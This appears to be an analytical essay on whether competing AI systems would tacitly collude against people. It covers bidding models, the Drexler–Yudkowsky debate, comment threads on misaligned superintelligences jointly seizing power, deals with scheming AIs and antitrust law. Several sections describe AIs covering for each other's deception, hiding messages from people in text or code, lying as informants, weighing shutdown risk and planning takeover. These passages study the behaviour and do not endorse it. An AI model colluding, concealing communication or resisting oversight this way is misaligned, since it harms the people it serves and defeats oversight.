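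Retaliation doesn't work when there is only one user and her interests and the systems' interests stay the same. A system can offer the aligned rule in every round, and no rival can win the user back by offering her something better. Rivals also can't punish the system by replacing it as her adviser, since it cares only about what she does. It can therefore guarantee itself the utility it gets under the aligned rule in every round, and it won't accept less over the long run. The rest of the proof holds with averages over rounds, so the user still gets within 2e of B, setting aside ties between equally good offers.

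With two users, the systems can trade favours. The table shows what A and B gain in each round when they can tell Ann and Ben separately.

| | B tells Ben | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| A tells Ann | A 1, B 1 | A 4, B 0 |
| A stays silent | A 0, B 4 | A 3, B 3 |

In a single round, each system does better by speaking, whatever the other does. Both speak and gain 1, although both would gain 3 from silence. Now suppose the rounds repeat and each system follows a reward-punishment strategy: stay silent while the other does, and after any disclosure inform its own user in every later round. Breaking the silence brings 4 now and 1 in each round after that. With discount factor d, silence holds if

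3/(1 − d) ≥ 4 + d/(1 − d), that is, if d ≥ 1/3.

Ann and Ben then get 0.1 in every round instead of 1, even though the condition for personalised models holds exactly. The systems don't have to exchange messages, because if A tells Ann, B's gain falls at once from 3 to 0. The threshold is lower than in the earlier bidding example, where it was 1/2 for two bidders.

Collina and colleagues compare personalised competition to a 1988 result by Thisse and Vives, in which firms that set a separate price for each customer end up in a prisoner's dilemma that benefits their customers. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party gains by competing, but all would gain more from mutual restraint. Playing the game repeatedly is the classic way for the parties to achieve that restraint.

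In *Who Is Really Playing?*, Shaki, Hartman and colleagues (2026) prove that AI providers can escape such dilemmas in a related model. The providers in this model advise large populations of clients who interact with each other, and each provider wants its own clients to do well on average. When play repeats, the providers can at least approximately sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone. This holds even though each provider sees only the actions in its own clients' games and never learns which provider advised the opponents.

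In Shaki and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, cooperation is good for the clients. If the clients were bidding for human support, however, cooperation would mean low offers. Several bidders who relied on the same AI provider might cooperate even without repeated rounds. In one example, one provider has 90 per cent of the players and another has the remaining 10 per cent. The large provider tells all its clients to cooperate in a single round, because they mostly meet each other. The small one tells its clients to defect and does better, so an independent bidder could still profit by offering people more.

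The theorem also assumes commitment. Collina and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that a released model has fixed weights and keeps little memory between sessions, but they expect it to become less realistic as AI agents change over time. Agents that remember how their rivals behaved could also more easily reward restraint and punish competition.

### Interests that all the systems share

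Systems may not need threats if they all gain from the same harm to the user. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) describes online platforms and sellers that, without communicating, jointly exploit weaknesses in shoppers' AI agents as each maximises its own profit. Market alignment would rule out such a strong shared interest, because no weighted average could cancel it.

Bidders for human support have such an interest, since they all prefer to give people less. In the earlier example, offers range from 10 to 100, and we can rescale people's utility to run from 0 to 1. As the offer rises, people gain and the winning bidder loses, so no weighted sum of the bidders' utilities with non-negative weights can rise with people's utility. The error e is therefore at least 1/2, which makes 2e at least 1, so a guarantee that people get within 2e of the best outcome rules out no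 outcome.

People can still get high offers in a single round of bidding, because each bidder wants to win. The systems in the theorem don't care which of them the user picks, so the theorem applies more to advice than to payment. Two rival systems might expose each other's faults to people deciding which one to support, because their interests conflict there. Neither has the same reason to tell people how much their support is worth, since both gain if people ask for too little.

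## The debate over whether AI systems would side with each other or with people

AI safety researchers have argued since at least 2015 about whether several highly capable AI systems would keep each other in check or join forces against people. Most of the debate concerns superintelligent systems, which would be far more capable than any human, and much of it took place in online comments. Neither side had experiments with such systems. But the disagreement depends on a few assumptions, and researchers can check several of them against the arithmetic of bidding, the experiments with today's programs, or history.

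### Conditions that make collusion fragile

Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that people could readily prevent superintelligent systems from colluding. If people asked such a system how to make AI safe, it might deceive them, so they would want other systems to check its answer. A common worry is that the checkers would cover for it. According to Drexler, whether the checkers would do so depends on how people set things up. The report lists five conditions that help collusion and five opposite conditions that disrupt it. Drexler added a sixth pair, on communication, in 2022.

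| | Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many |
| Effect of one defector | Collusion survives | Collusion fails |
| Similarity | Shared histories and goals | Different histories, opposed goals |
| Decisions | Repeated, and visible to all | Made once, and mostly hidden |
| Knowledge of the circumstances | Shared by all | Missing in important respects |
| Communication (added in 2022) | Free | Restricted to a few channels |

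Drexler thinks developers would often choose conditions that disrupt collusion anyway, for practical reasons. Several different systems produce better answers than one, and a varied group of critics catches more errors. A fixed model that keeps no memory treats every question as a one-off decision. Each system also needs only the information relevant to its own task.

The variety of critics matters at least as much as their number. If each critic has a one in five chance of exposing a particular deception, ten independent critics will all miss it only 11 per cent of the time. Ten copies of the same critic may all succeed or fail together, in which case they would miss it 80 per cent of the time. Adam Jermyn raised this problem in 2022, arguing that copies of one model were reasonably likely to collude and that nobody knew how to prevent it. In a reply collected in *All of Eric Drexler's Comments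 + Replies*, Drexler agreed that copies need careful handling. He said that people should often count them as a single source of information, and that many roles, such as designer and tester, call for systems that aren't copies.

Jermyn and Drexler also disagreed about what Drexler's argument had to prove. Drexler was disputing the claim that superintelligent systems would always collude, which a single workable arrangement is enough to refute. Jermyn replied that people choosing between safety methods need to know how likely each is to work, and Drexler agreed that these considerations have to be weighed.

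The experiments with simpler programs give mixed support to Drexler's list of conditions. Q-learning programs stopped colluding when they met a partner from a different training run, and language models charged less when one seller was patient and the other wasn't. But hiding wages from rival employers' programs made little difference, and the auction programs bid low even though they had no memory of past rounds. Four Claude sellers captured 79 per cent of the possible gain from collusion. The conditions may work better against a deliberate conspiracy than against programs that gradually learn to hold back from competing.

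Restricting communication has also proved difficult in practice, as with the roughly 1,200 agents that used an unauthorised message board. A contest for human support would probably meet more of the conditions that help collusion than Drexler's panel of critics does, because it might have only a few bidders who know each other well and make repeated public offers. People can design a panel of critics, but they may have no control over who bids for their support. One condition on the list would still help them, since a single bidder able to take all the available support, and willing to offer close to its full value, would be enough to end the bidders' restraint.

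### Cooperation through mutual prediction

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to warn about superintelligent AI, answered Drexler in 2022. He argued that if twenty systems much smarter than people can all do better by cooperating than by betraying each other, it is hubris to think people can make them choose betrayal. Without any ingenious plan, each system could simulate a range of systems it might be facing, estimate how likely they were to cooperate, and cooperate if the estimate was high enough.

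This kind of cooperation doesn't need repeated rounds, so it could occur even under Drexler's condition that systems decide only once. In the earlier example, where support is worth 100 to each of two bidders and the reserve offer is 10, bidders who meet only once compete fully because they can't punish each other in a later round. Suppose instead that each bidder predicts the other's choice correctly with probability q, and offers 10 if it expects the other to offer 10, and 100 otherwise.

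A bidder that offers 10 gains 45 on average if its rival predicts this correctly, and nothing if the rival wrongly expects a higher offer. Its expected gain is 45q. A bidder that offers slightly more than 10 gains almost 90 if the rival wrongly trusts it, and nothing otherwise, so its expected gain is 90(1 − q). Restraint therefore pays if

45q ≥ 90(1 − q), that is, if q ≥ 2/3.

This works only if the prediction matches what the bidder will do. Under ordinary game theory, a higher offer is still the bidder's better choice once the rival has made its prediction. Yudkowsky favours logical decision theory, in which an agent chooses as though it were setting the output of its reasoning wherever that reasoning runs, including inside a rival's simulation. Such an agent would not make the higher offer, provided its rival could tell that it reasons this way.

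AI systems may not be able to predict each other that well. Jonathan Paulson is sceptical in *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* (2023), comparing AI systems reading each other's code to humans trying to coordinate by looking at each other's MRI scans. Paulson also doubts that AI systems could merge their goals into one, as some researchers expect, since they may not have goals written down in a form that can be merged. Identical copies would find it much easier to predict each other, because they give the same response to the same input.

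Systems in larger groups need to judge each other more accurately in order to collude. In a group of twenty, each system has to convince nineteen others that it will cooperate. If each of the nineteen judges it correctly 95 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, all of them get it right only 38 per cent of the time. This supports Drexler's preference for many different systems. Having many systems helps less if they reason so similarly that they make the same mistakes, or if a few of them can hold offers down by themselves.

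Yudkowsky also argued that people couldn't join such a pact, because they can't predict the systems well enough. If they could predict them that well, they wouldn't need to play several systems off against each other, since they could negotiate with just one, or build one they knew would cooperate.

But people don't need to predict what an AI system will do if it delivers its side of a deal first. They often trade with companies whose plans they don't know. If an AI system offered money or a cure for a disease in return for access to computers, people could check that they had received it before granting access. They would need to predict the system's behavior if it offered a promise about the distant future, such as leaving people in control after it no longer needed them.

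Yudkowsky conceded that relatively weak AI systems might fail to cooperate with each other, but asked what anyone could do with them that would prevent stronger systems from destroying the world six months later. Drexler answered that the weaker systems could design and test defences, so that stronger systems would have little effect when they arrived. Yudkowsky considered it safer to build a single system that thinks only about one narrow engineering problem, because systems that watch each other for deception have to understand minds and deception, and that knowledge would also help them collude.

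### Is one system's gain the other's loss?

In the same discussion, two commenters disagreed over whether AI systems with different goals have anything to gain from working together. One thought they don't in the long run. If two systems each want to rebuild the galaxy in their own way, this commenter argued, only one can succeed, so an alliance would last only until one could overpower the other. This is a constant-sum game, in which the players' gains always add up to the same total, so each can gain only at another's expense. The other, TekhneMakre, replied that the total isn't constant, because people might turn both systems off. The table gives 1 to whoever ends up in control and 0 to everyone else.

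| Who ends up in control | System 1 | System 2 | People | Total for the two systems | Total for all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| System 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| People | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

TekhneMakre considered only the two AI systems. If they defeat people and then toss a coin for control, each has an expected payoff of 1/2, whereas both get 0 if people win. Yudkowsky endorsed this reply. The other commenter counted people as a third player, which makes the total payoff constant again. System 1 then has no more reason to ally with system 2 against people than with people against system 2. TekhneMakre objected that even this total can vary, because conflict wastes resources and a system may value the second half of the universe less than the first.

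The disagreement was largely about whether people are a possible ally or only a common threat. The table can't be used to settle this because it leaves out how strong each side is and whether each side keeps its promises. A later section discusses a formal model of such three-way alliances.

AI systems bidding for human support are not in a constant-sum game with each other, because they keep whatever they don't give to people. That comes to 90 a round if they hold back and almost nothing if they compete. Yudkowsky thought that a system might have an incentive to betray its partner if their goals were exact opposites, but that building such a pair was dangerous and required far more control over AI goals than anyone has. The other commenter replied that reversing a goal is easy, since a system that maximises the number of paperclips can be changed into one that minimises it.

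In the bidding example, however, even a partial conflict makes restraint harder to sustain. Let each bidder count its rival's gains as a loss to itself, with weight r between 0 and 1. Mutual restraint is then worth only 45(1 − r) a round to each bidder, while outbidding the rival still brings almost 90 once and nothing afterwards. Restraint holds if

45(1 − r)/(1 − d) ≥ 90, that is, if d ≥ (1 + r)/2.

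Bidders indifferent to each other's gains can sustain collusion if their discount factor is at least 1/2. The threshold rises to 3/4 if a rival's gain hurts half as much as one's own gain helps, and at r = 1, where the bidders' goals are exact opposites, no discount factor below 1 is high enough. People would therefore benefit from hostility between bidders even if it fell well short of Yudkowsky's extreme case. But bidders that make offers every day can easily reach a discount factor of 3/4, and a system hostile to its rivals may also harm bystanders.

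The commenter who saw people as a possible ally also hoped that some systems would partly share human goals. If two systems both wanted to keep people alive, but one wanted to remove their pleasure and the other wanted to increase it, they could compromise by keeping people alive and leaving their pleasure alone. This resembles the theorem on competing AI providers, in which biases in different directions cancel out. Another participant still pictured the twenty systems killing everyone and dividing up the universe, and thought the only difference would be that a little of what they created might be worth liking.

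### The tribe between two colonisers

Thane Ruthenis wrote the parable, told near the start, of a tribe that tries to play two colonising nations off against each other. Ruthenis considers mutual prediction plausible but thinks the tribe would lose even without it, because the nations can communicate with each other much more easily than with the tribe.

The tribe loses its deal gradually. Whenever the nation it has approached meets the rival, that nation can hint at the tribe's offer to win a concession. Each hint makes the rival more suspicious, so the planned trap is less likely to work and the tribe's offer is worth less. Each nation acts out of self-interest rather than loyalty, and has many more chances than the tribe to adjust the deal in its own favour.

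Ruthenis regards mutual prediction as the most extreme case of this advantage, since the systems could agree on an entire treaty without communicating. They might also hide messages from people in ordinary text or computer code.

Fast communication would help two bidders reach an explicit agreement, because they could settle sooner how to divide the gains. But a bidder that didn't fear retaliation or care about its reputation could still break the agreement. People could also close part of the gap with their own AI negotiators, if they had ones they could trust.

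One critic of the parable objected that deployed AI software usually answers a request and keeps no memory of it, so it would never attend all the meetings the parable describes. This objection applies to a model that checks hospital treatment plans one at a time. But an agent that competes for people's support over months or years would need a memory, and probably regular contact with its rivals.

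The reader who argued that the game was constant-sum also objected that colonial powers had rarely cooperated against native peoples. They had mostly raced and fought each other, the reader said, and native nations had chosen sides. Ruthenis asked how often the colonised had ended up better off for choosing sides. The reader answered that results varied a great deal, and that the Cherokee had fared much better than the Pequot or the Susquehannock, probably in part because of the allies they chose.

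### The Haudenosaunee between Britain and France

The Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, were a confederacy of five and later six nations in what is now New York State. They lived between the English colonies on the Atlantic coast and French Canada, and both empires needed them as trading partners and feared them as enemies. In 1701 the confederacy made peace with the French at Montreal, promising to stay neutral in future wars between France and England, and renewed its alliance with the English at Albany.

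For the next half-century, Britain and France both courted the Haudenosaunee with presents and trade. In the 1720s the Haudenosaunee let the French build a fort at Niagara and the British build one at Oswego, so neither empire controlled Lake Ontario's trade alone. In 1753 the Mohawk leader Hendrick, angry about land frauds and British neglect, declared the alliance with Britain broken. The British government told its colonies to repair it, and the following year their delegates met the Haudenosaunee at Albany with wagonloads of gifts.

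France and Britain had ambassadors, a shared diplomatic culture and regular peace conferences, so by Ruthenis's reasoning they should have been able to stop this costly rivalry. In 1713 the two powers signed the Treaty of Utrecht without consulting the Haudenosaunee, and in it France recognised the confederacy as subject to Britain. But French officers and traders kept courting the confederacy's members, because France still gained from every ally it could win.

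The Haudenosaunee lost most of their leverage without any collusion between Britain and France, because France's defeat left Britain with no rival for their support. Britain completed its conquest of Canada in 1760, and its commander in North America, Jeffery Amherst, soon cut back presents to Native nations and restricted gunpowder sales. In the 1763 Treaty of Paris, France gave up almost all its claims on the mainland east of the Mississippi, and no Native nation took part in the negotiations.

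Even after the rivalry between Britain and France ended, the Haudenosaunee kept Mohseni's second source of leverage, the losses that people can impose if bargaining fails. In 1763 many Senecas, members of the confederacy's westernmost nation, joined an uprising that captured eight British forts. Britain recalled Amherst, went back to giving presents, and issued a proclamation forbidding settlement west of the Appalachians. This leverage didn't last either. Most of the confederacy's nations fought for Britain in the American Revolution, and in 1783 Britain ceded their land to the United States in a treaty that didn't mention them.

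The critic's account fits better than Ruthenis's while Britain and France were competing, but Ruthenis's fits the peace treaties, in which the stronger powers settled matters between themselves. AI systems could move from rivalry to a settlement much faster than the two empires did, and they might need people less than the empires needed the Haudenosaunee. Either difference would leave people less time to use the rivalry to secure lasting gains, such as resources in their possession or defences they control.

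### Would one defector be enough?

The debate resumed in July 2025, in the comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025). Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had criticised AI 2027, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which misaligned AI takes over the world. Buterin hoped that people could defend themselves with AI systems that the leading system didn't control. Kokotajlo expected power to have become too concentrated for that by then. In his reading of the scenario, the systems of one American and one Chinese developer would absorb or outcompete almost everything else, and if the two could make a deal, the rest of the world would be excluded.

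Lukas Finnveden, an AI researcher, said that if there were several superintelligences and all were misaligned, they would probably be willing and able to overthrow humanity together and divide what they took. Tom Davidson, another researcher, asked why they would collude with each other rather than with some group of people. If even one of them sided with people, it could inform on all the others.

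A commenter called GideonF suggested that three AI systems that took over together might each get a third of all future resources, whereas one that helped people defeat the other two might get 80 per cent. On those figures, a system could expect to get more by helping people as long as that was more than about 42 per cent as likely to succeed as a joint takeover. However, the other two systems could offer it a larger share, and it would have to believe that people would really give it the 80 per cent.

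Ruthenis thought the idea was hopeless for a different reason. Ruthenis argued that people couldn't verify or enforce a deal with a superintelligence, and that it would betray them once they were no longer useful. Asking it for tools to check its honesty wouldn't help, because it could design the tools to mislead people.

Finnveden was less certain than that and favoured offering deals, but had three doubts about whether they would reliably prevent a takeover:

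- The systems would probably find some way to communicate with each other.
- People would be unlikely to make a credible offer of a large share of future resources.
- Above some level of AI capability, people probably couldn't judge which systems were misaligned, or which technical proposals would really leave people in charge.

Davidson replied that the systems could at best communicate with each other as well as they could with people. Ruthenis's argument about bandwidth suggests this is too optimistic, since two AI systems could exchange far more information in a minute than either could with a committee.

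Davidson had a stronger argument about promises. People can make commitments through courts and other institutions that they intend to preserve. AI systems planning a takeover would intend to break the law and lie, so their partners would have little reason to trust them. Davidson compared them to revolutionaries, who often turn on each other after destroying the rule of law. Finnveden answered that the systems wouldn't rely on promises, but would try to ensure that each still had some bargaining power after the takeover. Davidson agreed that AI systems might be more willing than people to do the work of setting up such arrangements.

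Davidson pointed out that a few people with resources could make a credible offer without everyone's agreement. Finnveden thought it less than 50 per cent likely that people would make the necessary offer, even if it could prevent a takeover. A few individuals also couldn't easily give an AI system lasting rights. That would probably require a government, although a system might be satisfied with something smaller, such as a large Bitcoin wallet.

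Finnveden's third doubt is the hardest to answer. Davidson thought people could understand some kinds of evidence, such as proof that a system had tried to copy itself out of its developer's control or had withheld an answer it knew to be correct. But a system that expected such evidence to be used against it would choose plans that were hard to explain. Informants may also lie. Suppose 10 out of 100 systems are plotting against people, and an informant hoping for a reward accuses all of them and a fifth of the innocent systems. It would accuse 10 plotters and 18 innocents, so only about 36 per cent of its accusations would be true.

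An informant would be useful in a different way against tacit collusion. Bidders that hold back without communicating have no plot to reveal, but people don't know what their support is worth, and a bidder could tell them it was worth 100 when everyone was offering 10. They could test the claim by asking the informant to bid accordingly, without having to judge anyone's motives. An offer of 60 would show that support was worth at least about that much to the informant, unless someone else was covering the loss. If the informant refused to back its claim with an offer, people would have little reason to believe it.

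### Paying AI systems to cooperate

Several proposals from 2025 onwards try to make such offers credible. People would pay an AI system for its help instead of being paid for theirs, but the leverage would still come from a better alternative to joining the other systems.

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, published in June 2025 by Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris, is about AI systems that conspire against people but are too weak to have a reasonable chance of taking over. Its opening scenario is set in March 2028. A developer has automated software engineering and is preparing a much more capable model, but its safety team has no idea whether the current model is working against them. The team could offer to pay the current model to reveal its misalignment and help with the next one. In a summary, Shlegeris writes that a system powerful enough to take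 over would probably refuse such a deal, but a weaker one might have no better option.

That gives people a reason to make offers early. It also answers part of the objection from Ruthenis, who assumed a superintelligence that could deceive people at will. People have a better chance of checking what a weaker system does in return for payment.

How much a system would have to be offered depends heavily on what it wants. A commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* argued that systems with diminishing returns, which value each additional resource less than the one before, would accept very little in return for cooperating. A system that would get nine tenths of everything it could want from 1 per cent of future resources would do better with a guaranteed 1 per cent than with a takeover that had an 80 per cent chance of success. At the same odds, a system that valued all resources equally,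 and expected a third of them after a takeover, would hold out for about 27 per cent.

Even the first system would need to trust the offer. If a share of the spoils after a takeover would satisfy it completely, it would need to be at least 89 per cent sure that people would hand over the 1 per cent before it accepted. Considering the offer would also be risky, because admitting misalignment could lead its developer to retrain it or shut it down. The same commenter suggested letting the system think the offer over in a scratchpad that its developer demonstrably couldn't read.

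The proposals differ in whom the AI system has to trust. An ordinary contract would be enough if the system expected courts to rule in its favour, but courts have little experience with an AI system as a party. The system could instead rely on particular people's personal promises. *Making deals with early schemers* describes a compromise in which a chartered trust would hold the resources and be legally required to pay. The system would then depend less on the goodwill of its developer, which might have reasons to back out once it had the information it wanted.

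*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends avoiding the problem where possible by prioritizing deals that both sides can complete soon and verify. A system that receives its payment within days doesn't need to trust a promise about the distant future. Prompt payment helps people for the same reason when they sell their support.

People would still have to find out what to offer an AI system. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* points out that a deal requires one side to want something and the other to know what it is. A system that conceals its goals may not reveal them until it trusts the people making the offer, and a system without stable goals may not value any offer enough to keep the deal.

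Payments for breaking ranks could also work against tacit collusion. Suppose people promised a bonus of R to the first bidder that raised its offer after a long period at 10. In the two-bidder example, restraint would then hold only if

45/(1 − d) ≥ 90 + R, that is, if d ≥ 1 − 45/(90 + R).

A bonus of 90 raises the threshold from 0.50 to 0.75, and a bonus of 360 raises it to 0.90. People would recover the first bonus after about one round of full competition and the second after about four. But if the bidders soon went back to offering 10, they could take turns raising their offers to collect the bonus, so people would have to make it depend on offers staying high.

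## Antitrust law: rent-setting software and the suit against AI developers

If two employers stop outbidding each other for workers without ever discussing it, they have usually broken no law in the United States or the European Union. Antitrust law forbids rivals from agreeing not to compete, and tacit collusion involves no agreement. People who wanted to keep AI systems bidding for their support would have to show that the systems or their owners had agreed, or find another rule that applied.

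### Why restraint without agreement is usually lawful

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, has banned contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade since 1890. All three require an agreement, which the Supreme Court described in 1946 as a meeting of minds. In 1954, in a case where the major film distributors had all refused to supply first-run films to a cinema near Baltimore, the Court held that such parallel conduct doesn't by itself prove an agreement. Since 2007 plaintiffs have had to allege facts that point to an agreement to avoid having their case dismissed at the outset.

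Courts accept indirect evidence of an agreement, such as a meeting shortly before prices moved, or an act that would make no sense for a firm acting alone. But the evidence has to suggest more than awareness of what rivals are doing. Four American phone carriers with about 90 per cent of the market raised their prices for text messages, and a T-Mobile manager complained in an email that the latest increase was "colusive". In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled for the carriers because the email didn't show that they had agreed to raise prices, and tacit collusion is not illegal.

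Donald Turner, a law professor who later ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, gave the classic defence of this rule in 1962. He argued that a firm with few rivals can't sensibly set a price without considering how they will react, so a court could hardly order it to ignore them, and the alternative would be for the court to set prices itself. Richard Posner answered in 1969 that firms choose to collude tacitly and would choose otherwise if the law punished it. Posner later became a judge, and in his text-messaging decision he acknowledged the difficulty Turner had raised.

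The same problem would arise with bids for human support, because a court that ordered two bidders to compete would have to know roughly what they would offer if they did. Turner's objection is weaker for software, because a court can order a company to change a program but can't order a manager to forget about rivals. Harrington therefore proposes banning particular kinds of pricing program, whether or not anyone made an agreement. Such a ban would need tests that can identify those programs, and the next section discusses them.

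European law is somewhat broader. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also covers "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation, even without a settled plan. Firms may still adapt to what they see their rivals doing. In 1993 the European Court of Justice ruled on wood pulp producers that had announced similar prices every quarter, in advance and at nearly the same time. It held that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if nothing else plausibly explains them. By that standard, the Perth petrol stations' public price filings would probably not have proved a concerted practice.

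A shared computer system can provide the contact between competitors that tacit collusion lacks. The administrator of a Lithuanian travel booking system sent the agencies using it a message about a plan to cap their online discounts at 3 per cent. In 2016 the European Court of Justice ruled that a national court could presume that agencies had colluded if they knew of the message and didn't object.

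Competition authorities have some powers that don't depend on an agreement. They can block a merger because it would make tacit collusion easier. In the bidding example, a merger that reduced three bidders to two would lower the discount factor needed for restraint from 0.67 to 0.50. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority can also investigate a whole market and order changes, including the sale of part of a business, if it finds that a feature of the market harms competition. Germany gave its cartel office a similar power in 2023. These are probably the closest existing tools for dealing with bidders that have learned to hold back, although they are slow and were designed for markets.

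### RealPage and the rents of competing landlords

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department and eight states sued it in August 2024, and in January 2025 they added six large landlords as defendants. RealPage denied wrongdoing and said that landlords were free to reject its recommendations.

According to the complaint, landlords competing for the same tenants sent RealPage private data on agreed rents, discounts, lease lengths and empty flats. RealPage trained its models on the pooled data, and its software recommended a rent for each type of flat, drawing on the rents nearby competitors were getting. Landlords could set the software to accept recommendations automatically, and RealPage's advisers pressed those who often rejected them. Some features also made the software slower to lower a rent than to raise it. One landlord said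 that using other subscribers' private data to suggest rents was "classic price fixing".

Each landlord had a contract to share its data with RealPage, and the Justice Department's complaint alleged that the landlords had also agreed to use the software in a way that aligned their rents. The department therefore didn't have to show that the landlords had met each other. A separate claim accused RealPage of monopolising the market for such software, of which it had about 80 per cent. The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated in December 2024 that pricing algorithms cost tenants in the buildings that used them an average of $70 a month.

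The Justice Department and RealPage proposed a settlement in November 2025. Under its terms, RealPage must:

- stop using competitors' private data when its software calculates a rent;
- train its models only on private data at least 12 months old;
- avoid models that estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state;
- remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts or aligned competitors' rents;
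- accept a court-appointed monitor and cooperate in the case against the landlords.

The settlement included no fine and no admission of wrongdoing. More than two dozen landlords and managers agreed in 2025 to pay a total of over $141 million to settle tenants' private lawsuits.

All of these terms concern what one supplier does with data from several landlords. Two landlords could still run separate programs that used only advertised rents, and if the programs learned to keep rents high, neither landlord would have breached the settlement. Using the same supplier is also not enough by itself to violate antitrust law. In August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled for Las Vegas hotels that had each licensed pricing software from Cendyn. By then the plaintiffs no longer argued that the hotels had agreed with each other, and the court held that the separate licences did not themselves restrain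 trade.

### The California and New York statutes

California's AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to every industry. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any method that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data to influence a price or commercial term. The law prohibits using or distributing one as part of a conspiracy, or while coercing someone else to adopt the terms it recommends. It also makes cases easier to bring, because a complaint under California antitrust law no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action.

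If the two GPT-4 sellers in Fish and colleagues' experiment had been Californian companies, a court might well have called their shared model a common pricing algorithm, because it was given the competitor's prices. Plaintiffs would still have had to prove conspiracy or coercion, and the experiment involved neither. Two Q-learning programs that competing firms had built separately would probably not count as a common pricing algorithm at all.

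New York's law, which took effect on 15 December 2025, covers only residential rents but comes closer to not requiring proof of an agreement. It applies to software that collects rents or similar information from two or more landlords, processes it and recommends rents or other lease terms. The law prohibits supplying such software to help landlords avoid competing, and knowingly or recklessly setting rents by its recommendations. It makes no exception for public data, so it might cover a landlord's own program that copied rivals' advertised rents from the internet, but it would not cover one that used only the landlord's own rents and vacancies. Dawid and colleagues' wage-setting programs learned to pay very low wages with that kind of limited information. RealPage sued to block the law in November 2025, arguing that its recommendations are protected speech.

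| Rule | What plaintiffs must show | Does it reach separate programs that learn restraint without shared data or software? |
|---|---|---|
| Sherman Act, section 1 | An agreement | No |
| Article 101 | An agreement or concerted practice | Not without some contact between the firms |
| RealPage settlement | RealPage broke its terms | No |
| California, AB 325 | A common algorithm, plus conspiracy or coercion | No |
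| New York rent law | Software that collects landlords' data and recommends terms | Perhaps, if it collects rivals' public rents |

### Applying the law to bids for human support

Antitrust law protects sellers as well as buyers. In 1948 the Supreme Court ruled against sugar refiners accused of agreeing on what to pay Californian farmers for sugar beets. In April 2025 a Nevada jury convicted a home-care executive of conspiring to fix nurses' wages. If two AI companies agreed to cap what they paid people for labour, data or electricity, they would be in much the same legal position as the refiners.

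A bid can consist of terms other than money. In 1980 the Supreme Court held that beer wholesalers had fixed prices by agreeing to stop giving shops interest-free credit. By the same reasoning, an agreement between AI companies to offer workers no training, or customers no guarantee of privacy, could be illegal. California's definition of price includes anything of value given in payment and also covers workers' pay.

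Political support is different, because antitrust law governs commerce. Since 1961 the Supreme Court has protected companies that lobby together, even if their aim is to hurt a competitor. If two AI developers agreed not to outbid each other in promises to voters, a court would probably find that they hadn't restrained trade in any market. Paying people for their votes is a crime in the United States, so the law couldn't encourage companies to bid for votes with money anyway. Permission to build a data centre can involve both commerce and politics. Rigging bids in a public auction for land is illegal, but two companies may jointly ask a legislature for lower taxes in return for building there.

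The law can also stop people from combining to ask for more. In 1983 lawyers in Washington, D.C., refused to take new court-appointed criminal cases until the city paid them more, and it did. The Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that they had fixed prices. Employees are exempt when they bargain through unions, but independent contractors generally aren't. A group of freelancers that set a minimum price for helping to train AI systems might therefore break the law, while two companies that stopped outbidding each other for that work, without agreeing to, would not.

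If AI systems did reach an agreement, their owners would be the obvious defendants, because an AI system isn't a legal person and can't be sued. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has warned AI companies that human operators, not the tools, are accountable for "rogue" AI (Bolt, 2026, *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*). A 2016 European ruling on outside contractors could serve as a model. It makes a company liable for a contractor's collusion if the company controlled the contractor, knew of the plan, or could reasonably have foreseen it and accepted the risk. Because so many published experiments have shown pricing agents colluding, a company that told one to maximise profit could hardly claim that collusion was unforeseeable.

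Even clear liability deters nobody unless plaintiffs can prove their case. Under American law, successful plaintiffs recover three times their losses. In the two-bidder example, restraint costs people 90 a round and brings each bidder 45. Triple damages of 270, split equally, would cost each bidder 135. If people win with probability p, restraint stops paying when

135p > 45, that is, if p > 1/3.

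With ordinary damages, a bidder that colluded would pay back only its gains, so even if it were certain to lose in court, it would be no worse off than if it had competed. But if the law requires proof of an agreement and there was none, its chance of losing is close to zero, and multiplying the damages does little to deter collusion.

If nobody controlled an AI bidder, courts could still order banks to freeze its accounts, data centres to stop running it, or other companies to stop dealing with it. These orders would work only while the bidder depended on people and firms that obey courts. If that dependence ended, people would lose both the legal remedy and their bargaining leverage. Antitrust law is more useful earlier, when companies still own the bidders and can lose money.

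### A lawsuit over slowing down

In September 2026 the agreement requirement became an issue for AI developers themselves. On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing AI development for safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, according to a lawsuit described in the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Four paying AI subscribers filed the suit against the companies in a federal court in California on 18 September, and they want to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

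*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) sets out the argument in Buist v. Anthropic. The subscribers allege that the four companies violated section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to improve their competing products more slowly. They seek triple damages and an injunction. Their complaint relies on press reports and executives' public statements, without leaked documents or secret witnesses, and describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

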